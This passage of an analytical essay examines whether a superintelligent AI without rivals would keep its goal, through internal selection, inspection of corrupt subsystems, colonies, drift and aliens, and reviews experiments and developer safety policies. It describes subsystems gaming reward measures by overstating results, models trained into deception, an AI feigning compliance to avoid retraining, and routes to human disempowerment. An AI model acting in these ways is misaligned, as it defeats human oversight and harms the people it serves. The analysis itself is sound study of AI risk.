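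He gives three reasons not to leave this to the market. The more efficient agents might steal from the others or get laws changed in their own favour. Some of the favoured agents might come to want different things. And even if everyone wanted such agents to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so too few people would contribute. A single AI that controls everything doesn't have this last problem, but its parts could still steal from each other or come to want different things.

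A local power that tried the same policy would fail. If it taxed its fastest-growing agents while its neighbour did not, its economy would grow more slowly and selection would favour the neighbour. Bostrom argues that a singleton avoids this problem because it has no external competitors, so growing slowly would not put it at a selective disadvantage.

### Selection among the parts

Selection could still act among the parts of an AI that has no rivals. An AI that runs a whole planet will probably consist of many copies and subsystems, all of which need energy and computing power. If some parts get more of these resources than others, and their copies inherit the traits that got them more, the conditions for natural selection hold inside the AI.

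Suppose the AI gives more computing power to subsystems that report good results. One subsystem learns something that makes it slightly overstate its results. The AI therefore gives it more computing power and makes more copies of it. Some of these copies help decide how the AI measures results, and they recommend measures on which they score well. The subsystem's influence grows even if none of its copies plans to rebel.

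Millidge expects that some of the minds inside a cooperating super-mind would start reproducing for themselves, as cancer cells do in a body, and he calls this "mind cancer".

A healthy cell divides only when it receives the right signals. It repairs most damage to its DNA, and usually destroys itself if the damage is too great. Mutations can disable these controls one by one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cell needs three particular mutations to become cancerous, and that each has a one in a million chance of occurring at each cell division. The chance of all three occurring in one division is one in a million trillion. But if the first mutation makes a cell divide slightly more often than its neighbours, it may soon have a million descendants, and one of them will probably get the second. That cell's descendants multiply in turn until one gets the third. Selection within the body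 favours every step, even though the tumour may eventually kill the body and die with it.

Most people live for decades without a dangerous cancer. Elephants have vastly more cells than mice but nothing like a proportionally higher risk of cancer, probably because large animals evolved better defences. Those defences could evolve because animals that died young of cancer left fewer offspring. There is no population of singletons, so selection has never favoured singletons that control their parts well. The absence of selection among singletons protects a singleton's policies, but it also means that the singleton has to design its own defences and may not get a second try.

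It would have one big advantage over a body, which is that it could inspect its parts directly. Suppose a corrupt part grows 1 percent a day faster than the honest ones. Starting as one part in a billion, it will make up half of the AI in less than six years. Now suppose the AI inspects a random fraction $m$ of its parts each day and removes any that it finds to be corrupt. If an inspection detects a corrupt part with probability $d$, and the corrupt part's growth advantage is $s$ per day, the corruption shrinks roughly when

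$$m\,d > s$$

If inspections catch half of the corrupt parts they examine, the AI has to inspect at least 2 percent of its parts every day. If inspecting a part takes as many resources as the part uses in a day, the AI uses at least 2 percent of its resources on inspections. This is a form of diversion in which the AI competes with its own parts instead of outside rivals.

Greater absolute capability helps if it lets the AI inspect its parts better or with fewer resources, but the parts may also get better at hiding. The AI can also reduce $s$, for instance by no longer rewarding parts for self-reported results. This is Bostrom's remedy again, and its weakness is that the parts that gain most under any system of rewards include those that have learned to look like the favoured type or to influence whoever sets the rewards.

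Selection may also happen at several levels at once. Even if an AI policed its copies perfectly, habits of thought might compete for influence inside each copy, and ideas might spread from one copy to another. Carlsmith cites selection at many levels of abstraction as a reason to doubt that anyone could fully control competition. He asks whether all these processes would have to be shut down, and what that would mean.

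### Distant colonies

Central control becomes harder as an AI spreads out. Millidge suggests that ancient empires stopped growing largely because their rulers depended on generals who might seize power and officials who might keep the taxes. Instead of relying on such people, an AI could send out copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them, but its messages couldn't travel faster than light. A mind built around a star would be several light minutes across, so a thought that involved all of it would take minutes, and a thought that also involved Alpha Centauri would take years.

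Suppose the AI has a colony ten light years away, and the corrupt part from the previous example appears there. It controls half the colony in less than six years, but news of it takes ten years to reach the centre, and any orders in response would arrive 20 years after the corruption began. The colony therefore has to police itself, and the centre has to trust it to do so.

Bostrom regards this as basically a technical problem. In a footnote, he suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require each colonist's successors to have the same desire, and another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could also put off colonising space until it knew how to do this.

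An endless line of successors has a chance of staying loyal forever only if each successor's chance of defecting falls towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10 for the first successor, 1 in 20 for the second, 1 in 30 for the third, and so on. Although these chances approach zero, the probability that the whole line stays loyal drops to about 47 percent after 1,000 successors and keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of defection instead halves each time, starting from 1 in 10, the line has about an 81 percent chance of staying loyal forever. An AI with many colonies would need much smaller chances of defection than these, since every colony starts its own line.

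A colony that broke away would be the AI's first rival. Millidge thinks an AI wouldn't send a probe if it expected the probe's goals to diverge, because the AI would gain nothing. This conclusion seems hasty. If a probe had an even chance of keeping its goal, sending it to an empty galaxy would yield half a galaxy of paperclips on average. The AI has reason to hold the probe back only if divergence is almost certain or if the resulting colony could threaten what the AI already has.

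### Errors that nobody punishes

Goals can also change when no part has any advantage over the others. Suppose an AI consists of $N$ copies, and it replaces each one that wears out with a duplicate of another chosen at random. Each duplicate has a small chance $\mu$ of coming out with a different goal, which makes it no better or worse at surviving. Every generation then produces $N\mu$ copies with new goals. Each of these has a $1/N$ chance that its descendants will eventually make up the whole AI. The long-run rate at which new goals take over is therefore

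$$N\mu \times \frac{1}{N} = \mu$$

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the same result for mutations that don't affect survival. A trillion copies are no safer than a thousand in this respect. The AI has to make fewer errors or find a way to remove them.

Competition would remove errors that made an AI less competitive. It wouldn't protect a love of paperclips, which gives no competitive advantage, but it would keep the AI alert and efficient. People sometimes hope that an agent with slack, or resources beyond what it needs to survive, would use them for what it values. Millidge argues that slack mostly produces drift instead, because most departures from an optimum are bad and lead to strange things that nobody values. He adds that a lone super-mind wouldn't need consistent preferences, since nobody could exploit it. For example, it might prefer paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and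 pins to paperclips. Among traders, it would pay a little for each exchange until it had nothing left. Alone, it could recast the same steel forever and lose most of its output.

Hanson worries that governments without rivals would decay too. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares systems that improve over time with systems that decay. As programmers add features to software, its parts come to depend on one another, so it becomes harder to change and its owners eventually replace it. Legal systems also grow more tangled, although reformers such as the emperor Justinian have sometimes simplified them. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. But biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves as their members die and are replaced. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would resemble, and asks whether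 keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

Some of his examples are less worrying for a singleton than they look. Slow growth matters to an old firm mainly because younger firms can take its customers. Software decays largely because its users and hardware keep changing, and those changes might stop once an AI had the best technology available. The fall of empires is more worrying, since an empire may collapse from internal causes.

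A character in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue posted online, describes how organisations without rivals could get worse until they are only just competent enough not to destroy themselves. They can then survive one crisis but not two at once. Suppose there are two kinds of crisis, each with a 10 percent chance of happening in any century. Both happen in the same century 1 percent of the time, so such an organisation has a 63 percent chance of collapsing within 10,000 years. If there were a third, equally likely kind of crisis, but the organisation could survive any two at once, its chance of collapsing over the same period would be less than 10 percent. A singleton therefore has a reason to stay more robust than an ordinary century requires, even though no competitor forces it to.

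Hanson makes a separate argument about culture in *Our Big Oops*. He compares cultural evolution to driving a car, which stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough for its speed and the road's bends. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and when one drifted into harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single elite culture that spans the world. Cultures also change faster now, and war, famine and disease destroy far fewer of them. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, Hanson considers selection between cultures more important than selection within them, and he thinks the same of species.

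Some of this drift is random, but some has a direction. Hanson thinks people may be returning to habits that farming cultures had trained out of them, such as working less and showing less self-control. An AI might have a similar problem if its training suppressed tendencies that came back once training stopped.

Stronger government could make the drift worse. Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that stronger government would let places function with less competition, so cultures with harmful goals would get worse faster and cultures with useful ones would improve faster. He expects this to be good in the long run, after a painful transition, because cultures would vary more. But that variety helps only if there are several cultures for selection to act on, and under one world government there might not be.

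"Harmful" here means harmful to a culture's survival and growth. A culture could drift in this sense without changing its values, or it could change its values completely and keep growing. Hanson cares about survival because a lineage has to last to achieve anything. A lone AI needs to last too, but it doesn't need to be as competitive as possible.

### Can a goal be stored exactly?

A digital AI could use the error correction that Assadi describes, a defence against drift that no human culture has had.

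Suppose the AI's goal takes a billion bits to write down, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would collect about a thousand errors a year. Now suppose the AI keeps eleven copies, compares them every year, and resets each bit to the majority value. A bit is lost only if at least six of the eleven copies get it wrong in the same year. The chance of losing even one of the billion bits in a trillion years is less than one in a trillion.

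The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Comparing the eleven records would not reveal the error if one faulty update had reached all of them, or if a corrupt part controlled the comparison.

An exact record of an agent's goals protects them only if its meaning also stays the same. A country's courts can change what its constitution requires without altering a word of it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might discover a kind of matter that its record doesn't cover and have to decide whether a clip made of it counts. Bostrom warned that learning can change an agent in ways nobody foresees. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

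He suggests "safety pacts" as a partial solution. Before an agent modifies itself, it gives others it trusts the power to reverse the change if its old self would have disapproved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. How well this works depends heavily on which earlier version the copy uses for comparison. Suppose each upgrade reduces the weight an AI gives to paperclips by half a percent, and its overseer can detect only changes larger than 1 percent. If the overseer compares each version with the one before it, it will approve every upgrade, and after 500 upgrades only 8 percent of the original weight will be left. If it compares each version with the original, it will object at the third upgrade. But the original copy may not understand a mind 500 upgrades ahead well enough to judge what that mind values.

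Exact storage is therefore a better reply to the argument about culture than to the argument about decay. An AI could have a master copy to check itself against, which no human culture has. But a perfect record of its goal wouldn't save the AI if its machinery or institutions failed.

Hanson himself has suggested that a clear goal might help prevent decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he recalls a proposal for governments to tie their decisions to a measurable long-term outcome. If a collapsing civilisation couldn't achieve that outcome, pursuing it might be enough to prevent the collapse. He then says that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values. A paperclip maximiser without rivals could be such a government.

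### Neighbours from elsewhere

An AI that controls everything within reach may still expect to meet others later. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from two planets meet. An AI that had stopped growing in order to make paperclips might then face one that had kept growing.

Hanson has argued that such neighbours probably exist. According to his university home page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he used a model of "grabby aliens" to estimate the Great Filter, which is whatever stops most lifeless matter from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The argument starts from how early we seem to have appeared. If advanced life needs several unlikely steps, we might expect most of it to arise much later, on planets around small stars that will far outlast the Sun. Hanson's explanation is that some civilisations expand quickly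 and keep what they take, which prevents later ones from evolving, so we had to appear before they filled the universe. We might not see them yet because they travel so fast that they arrive soon after their light does.

Carlsmith thinks people are far too confident that we will meet aliens. He finds the grabby aliens reasoning "very fancy" and prefers the simpler explanation that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large. He wouldn't be surprised if no aliens were close enough to ever reach us, though he says he could be wrong. He accepts that a civilisation that limited its own competitiveness would lose to fully developed power-maximising aliens, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them.

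The AI may have to act before it knows who is right. Suppose it can spend a fifth of its resources on defences that would certainly protect the rest, and that without them it would lose everything if aliens came. It can expect to keep more by building the defences if it thinks the chance of aliens coming is above 20 percent. If they never come, it has still given up a fifth of its paperclips because of rivals that may not exist. At Carlsmith's odds it might build nothing, or wait, since an AI that is still expanding would gain much of the strength it needed anyway.

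### Limits set by nature

Even an AI that was certain it was alone couldn't make infinitely many paperclips. Matter and energy are limited, and the universe's expansion carries some galaxies out of reach every year, so an AI that grows 10 percent more slowly reaches fewer galaxies.

These losses aren't compromises in the sense used here, because physical law would limit what the AI could achieve even if nobody opposed it. For an AI without rivals, scarcity also doesn't favour either paperclips or staples. If the AI wants both, it can't make them from the same atom, but it divides the atoms according to how much it values each. When rivals compete, scarcity favours goals that leave more resources for growth.

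Even without rivals, an AI would find some goals harder to achieve or survive with than others. An AI that wants a perpetual motion machine will never get one, and an AI that wants to do nothing may die because it lets its power stations fail. But the AI that wants the machine keeps its goal, and no other agent takes over from the one that does nothing. Natural hazards set a fixed standard of upkeep, which an AI can meet with almost any goal.

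### Rivals at its own level

The claim that an AI without rivals faces no pressure is therefore too strong. One could defend it by counting corrupt parts, breakaway colonies and future aliens as rivals, since all of them could oppose or displace the AI. But then perhaps no large AI would ever be without rivals, and we would learn very little from the claim.

An AI without rivals is free only of pressure from agents at its own level. Even then, unless it is confident that no such rivals will appear, it may start preparing for them. How much it loses to its own parts depends on how well it can inspect and correct them, and therefore on its capability relative to those parts rather than to any outside agent.

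These losses could also be much smaller than those an AI suffers among peers. In the example above, inspections took 2 percent of the AI's resources, whereas the paperclip maximiser would give up 99 percent of the universe even under a perfect treaty with a hundred peers. But if a corrupt part escapes inspection for long enough, the AI could lose its goal as completely as it would to an outside rival.

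## What do experiments and firms show?

Nobody can yet observe superintelligent AIs competing, but language models, AI companies and ordinary firms already face competition, and what happens to them bears on parts of the theory.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*.

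A model wrote pitches for real products listed on Amazon in the sales setting, campaign statements for real candidates in the election setting, and posts about news articles in the social media setting. It wrote two versions of each message. A separate language model then played 20 people with different personalities, who each read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two training methods. In the first, rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever version of a message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In the second, text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's written comments on the two versions. El and Zou then compared each trained model's messages with those of the untrained model, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.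 They used another language model, GPT-4o, to check for false claims and other harmful content.

With text feedback, the results were as follows:

| Setting and model | Win rate against untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
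| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts also became more common. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased under both methods.

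Some of the false claims were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For Llama, rejection fine-tuning raised the win rate by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, while text feedback raised the win rate by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14 percent. That 14 percent rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more, nearly tripling.

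El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). So at least in sales, the training made the model more persuasive to real people as well as to simulated customers.

Gains in success usually came with losses in honesty, which El and Zou interpret as a trade-off, but the two did not always go together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches contained 57 percent more misrepresentation but won only 50.08 percent of the time, which was almost no gain. Llama became more successful on social media while also becoming more accurate. Training a third group of models on messages picked at random would help. If those models also became less honest, the audience's preferences would not be the whole explanation.

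In this experiment, the audience's choices determined which messages the next version of the model would imitate. No model decided to give up honesty to beat a rival, so the process resembles selection more than an agent revising its goal. Both versions of each message came from the same model, so a monopolist could train a model the same way by testing pairs of drafts on its customers.

Honesty also wasn't clearly a final goal of these models. They had instructions to stay truthful, but many of their messages became less truthful. This suggests that instructions give weak protection against training that rewards something else, which matters if developers compete for users. But it leaves open whether an agent that valued honesty for its own sake, and understood that the training would make it less honest, would allow that change.

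Games that simulate a race to build AI are more relevant to the question, because the players can respond to their rivals. But in one of the games mentioned earlier, changing the framing could reverse how language models behaved when they were behind, so it is hard to infer what the models would do in a real contest.

### What two developers have promised

AI companies face a choice like that of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, because taking precautions gives rivals time to catch up. Two of these companies have safety policies that include provisions about their rivals.

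Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to state its main commitment without reference to anyone else. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could fit two years of AI progress into one), or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

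In the other situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic therefore commits to waiting if it is well ahead, or if its rivals are also careful. It makes no such promise if it has close rivals with weak safeguards, which is the case where the theory predicts the most pressure. The clause also doesn't specify how large a "significant lead" is.

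The company's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, but is likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second reason. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a higher capability level could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce it.

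*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers didn't, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that if the policy depended on what others did, it could have said so directly, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

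Anthropic's rivals clearly changed its policy, but it is unclear from the document whether they compromised its goal. If the company's final goal is to make the whole world safer, it has only changed its plan, as a paperclip maximiser does when it switches from steel to aluminium. If it also valued keeping its own models below a fixed level of risk as an end in itself, it has given up something it cared about.

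Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keep the clause. Version 3.4, from July 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) says that an earlier edit with the same effect was a clarification, because the company had always been free to pause. But it still promises to pause only under certain conditions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system above one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards. This exception depends on rivals' safeguards, not on OpenAI's lead. OpenAI must first judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.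 It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

OpenAI reasons that its own precautions can achieve less once a dangerous system is on the market. A rival far behind OpenAI could still trigger this clause if its system had crossed the threshold. The clause therefore depends on the rival's absolute capability and how carefully it has acted, not on how close it is to OpenAI.

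An invented scale shows how much the last condition restrains OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 80 and a rival releases a comparable system with safeguards at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 if it judged that overall risk would hardly change. A rival with the same rule couldn't then drop to 39, because it would already be the less protective of the two, so the race would stop. But if the rival had no such rule, it could drop to 20, and OpenAI could then follow it to 21.

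Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified a model as reaching the highest cybersecurity threshold.

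Both companies say they want to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, so they were evidently thinking along the same lines as the theorists. Their policies show that developers take the theory seriously enough to plan around it, but they aren't independent evidence that the theory is right.

### When developers slowed down anyway

The companies' actions since then fit the theory less well. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

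Two months later, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

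Neither company waited until it had no close rivals before showing restraint. This counts against the idea that competition between near equals removes all restraint at once, but not against the idea that it removes some. Falling slightly behind was fatal in the contest among ten AIs, but evidently not for these companies. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although the delay may not have been the reason.

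These accounts mostly come from the companies themselves, which want to be known as careful. We also don't know how much longer they would have paused without competitors. OpenAI argues that developers need shared standards so that the more cautious ones aren't at a disadvantage, which suggests it would like to be more careful than competition allows.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also push developers towards safety. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks the effect is strong, but accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom.

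If Amodei is right, a goal that looks like a handicap may partly make up for the disadvantage it creates, but only because engineers and customers happen to care about safety. A paperclip maximiser couldn't recruit anyone this way unless its trading partners also liked paperclips. Amodei adds that the effect works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A leader that wants to set an example therefore has a reason to keep racing, much like the AI that spends a long time extending its lead before making any paperclips.

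### People under competition

Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, invited research teams to design experiments to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random, and ran them online with more than 18,000 participants.

On average, competition made behaviour less moral by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, this would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The effect varied a lot between experimental designs, by more than chance would explain.

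This result is much milder than the theory's worst cases, in which competitors give up everything. But the participants played for small sums in a single session, and none could be driven out of existence. Small effects can also build up over time, as the difference in growth between the two lineages of AIs did. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show whether something similar would happen over many rounds of selection.

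The variation between designs is also a reason for caution about *Moloch's Bargain*. El and Zou used one basic design in three settings, and another equally reasonable design might have produced a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

### Managers who were safe from takeover

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what happens when managers become harder to replace. If a company performs badly, another can buy it and replace its managers. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. These laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare factories in the same place whose parent companies were protected from takeover to different degrees.

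After the laws passed, protected companies paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. The managers apparently wanted to avoid difficult decisions and conflict with their staff rather than build empires, and they could do this once they were harder to replace.

This evidence bears on the claim about relative capability because the laws weakened the people who could remove the managers but didn't make the managers any better at their jobs. The managers then acted more on their own preferences, as the theory predicts. But their companies still had competitors, so the managers were only partly free of pressure.

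The same result looks different to the owners, who wanted profits. The threat of takeover had kept the managers working towards them, and when it receded, part of the company began to pursue something else. An AI without rivals could have the same problem with its subsystems, because some of them might have served its goal well only while outside competition punished waste. Whether insulation from outside pressure protects a goal therefore depends on whether the goal belongs to the whole organisation or to the part that gained freedom.

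### A test that would separate the two

This evidence doesn't show whether an AI needs to outmatch its rivals or only to be powerful, because none of these studies varies absolute capability and the gap between rivals separately. El and Zou's two models are about the same size. The AI companies have become far more capable, but so have their competitors. Huber and colleagues varied whether people competed, and the takeover laws changed how easily managers could be displaced.

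As a modest first step, researchers could extend *Moloch's Bargain* by training both small and large models and having each compete against a weaker, an equal or a stronger rival instead of another draft of its own. If absolute capability is what matters, large models should stay more honest even against rivals of the same size, perhaps because they write well enough to persuade customers without misleading them. If relative capability is what matters, small and large models should be about equally honest when they are well ahead of their rivals, and about equally deceptive when they are evenly matched with them.

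This would still test training. To test the choices of agents, researchers could train AIs to value making paperclips in a simulated economy where paperclips have no other use. Each AI would divide its resources between paperclips, growth, defence and attack, and could make deals with others. They could vary capability by giving copies of the same model more or less computing time and better or worse tools, so that stronger and weaker AIs would start with the same values.

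Suppose the researchers scored capability by having each AI play alone. They could then compare these conditions:

| The AI's capability | Its rival's capability | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 3 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| 60 | No rival | n/a | n/a |

Raising both the AI and its rival from 10 to 60 changes absolute capability without giving either side a lead. Keeping the AI at 60 while its rival falls from 60 to 20 changes only its relative position. An AI at 30 facing a rival at 10 has the same ratio as 60 against 20 and the same gap as 60 against 40, so it would help to show whether the ratio or the gap matters. The AI with no rival provides the baseline for measuring what the others have lost.

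A further condition could put the AI at 60 against six rivals at 20 each. It would be stronger than any one of them but only half as strong as all of them together. Running this condition with and without binding agreements would show how much the rivals' ability to combine matters.

The researchers would need to measure each kind of compromise separately. They could measure concession by what an AI gives away in deals, and diversion by what it spends on arms or extra growth. To detect revision, they could put the AI alone in a new economy after the contest and see what it makes. It would go back to making paperclips if it had only conceded, but not if its goal had changed. To measure replacement, they could let successful AIs copy themselves and count how many paperclip makers were left after many rounds.

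If the simulation decided fights by the ratio of the two sides' strengths, the researchers would have assumed much of what they wanted to test. They should instead use a game that the AIs win through their own play, such as a market or a complex strategy game. They should also vary whether the AIs know when the game will end, because an AI that knows can put off making paperclips until the last round.

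Such an experiment would still use AIs far weaker than the ones the theory is about, and training might not give them a real final goal. A model that had only learned to act the part of a paperclip maximiser might drop the act as soon as another part seemed more fitting, and this would look like revision. The researchers could check for this by changing the game's story but not its incentives. Because Huber and colleagues' results varied so much, the researchers would also need to run the test in many games before trusting the answer.

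## What should we predict in each scenario?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, predictions about AIs with rivals have to come from theory. The table below covers five situations an AI might be in. In all of them, the AI has a definite final goal, such as making paperclips, and can use every resource it gets to pursue that goal.

| Situation | Compromise to expect | Does the AI's initial goal predict the outcome? | What would overturn the prediction |
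|---|---|---|---|
| One AI without rivals | Little concession, some diversion to policing its own parts | Very well, if it took control quickly and stores its goal reliably | Internal drift, breakaway colonies, aliens |
| A leader with trailing rivals | Diversion to keep the lead, concessions to stop rivals from uniting | Well if the lead lasts, poorly if it doesn't | A coalition, fast copying, or a lead that suddenly grows |
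| A few peers bound by agreement | Concession, or revision if they merge | Only for its own share | Cheating, newcomers, or one party's breakthrough |
| Many peers without agreement | Diversion, then perhaps revision or replacement | Poorly | Patience, strong defences, secure property |
| An AI weaker than humanity combined | Concession to humans, or revision or replacement by its developers | Poorly at first, perhaps better later | Deception, rapid growth, or humans who don't act together |

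For an AI without rivals, the goal that matters is the one it has when its last rival disappears, which may not be the one its makers gave it. Everyone else's future would depend on that goal, because property rights would survive only at the AI's whim, as Millidge (2026) points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. In his talk, Millidge adds that a singleton is hard to escape once it exists, so a world with many AIs may eventually become a singleton. If the AIs merged to form it, their compromises with each other would become permanent.

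Predictions about a leader should depend on both the size of its lead and whether that lead is growing or shrinking. A leader that is losing its lead may attack, or it may make a deal while it can still get good terms.

Millidge distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing AIs from a world with almost infinitely many. He thinks game theory suits the first and the tools of economics and evolution suit the second. An agreement is also harder to keep among many AIs, because more pairs have to trust each other. Four AIs form 6 pairs, while 101 form 5,050. If three equal AIs have a treaty and one of them wants paperclips, we can expect about a third of the resources to become paperclips. If thousands of AIs compete without a treaty, knowing which goals slow an AI down is more useful than knowing which goals the AIs started with.

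For an AI weaker than humanity combined, the main threat is its developers, who can retrain it or switch it off. The AI therefore has a reason to behave as they want whatever its goal is, so we can learn little from its behaviour about what it would do with more power. But humans rarely all act together. A company that profits from giving its AI more control may do so even if most other people would object, and the AI could gain influence this way without being strong enough to take it.

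### Far beyond humans, but among peers

Suppose again that the paperclip AI and its hundred peers have 10 units of capability each and all human institutions together have 1. If everyone divides the available resources peacefully in proportion to capability, the paperclip AI gets just under 1 percent. It concedes almost 99 percent to the other AIs and only a tenth of 1 percent to humans.

Now suppose every AI's capability doubles each year for ten years while humans stay at 1 unit, and then the AIs and humans divide the resources again. The paperclip AI's share hardly changes, but the humans' share falls to about one part in a million. So even if the AI gains no advantage over its peers, becoming more powerful removes nearly all of its reason to concede anything to humans.

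So competition among AIs does not by itself protect people. Whether the AIs fight, trade or sign treaties with each other, people could be left with nothing. One commenter on Millidge's talk expects coordinating AIs to look like a single agent to outsiders, much as humans do to a wild animal that strays into their territory. Another points out that people learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

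Humans would have little to offer if they tried to play the AIs off against each other. If two blocs of fifty AIs were about to fight, and each bloc had 500 units, adding humanity's 1 unit to one side would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 50.05 percent in the ratio form with $m = 1$. Humans would have a stronger position if the AIs still needed them to run chip factories and power stations, or if humans could destroy a lot in a war. Both advantages would shrink as the AIs built their own factories and improved their defences.

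People would be safer if some of the powerful AIs cared about them. If twenty of the hundred and one did, humanity's side would have 200 units of capability instead of 1. Millidge compares this to how societies contain criminals. A rogue AI need not cause a catastrophe if enough other AIs are on people's side and attacking isn't much easier than defending. He also thinks a world with many AIs gives people more than one chance to get an AI's goals right, because they can learn from mistakes with earlier systems. However, if caring for people slows an AI's growth, selection could gradually reduce the share of resources that such AIs control.

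### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to take part. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. If AIs did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would also have little incentive to represent its citizens.

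Competition drives this process. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that lets AIs decide, and people have less reason to learn skills they expect AIs to take over. Kulveit and colleagues think the process would be hard to resist because the economy, politics and culture affect one another. For example, voters might want laws that protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and the voters.

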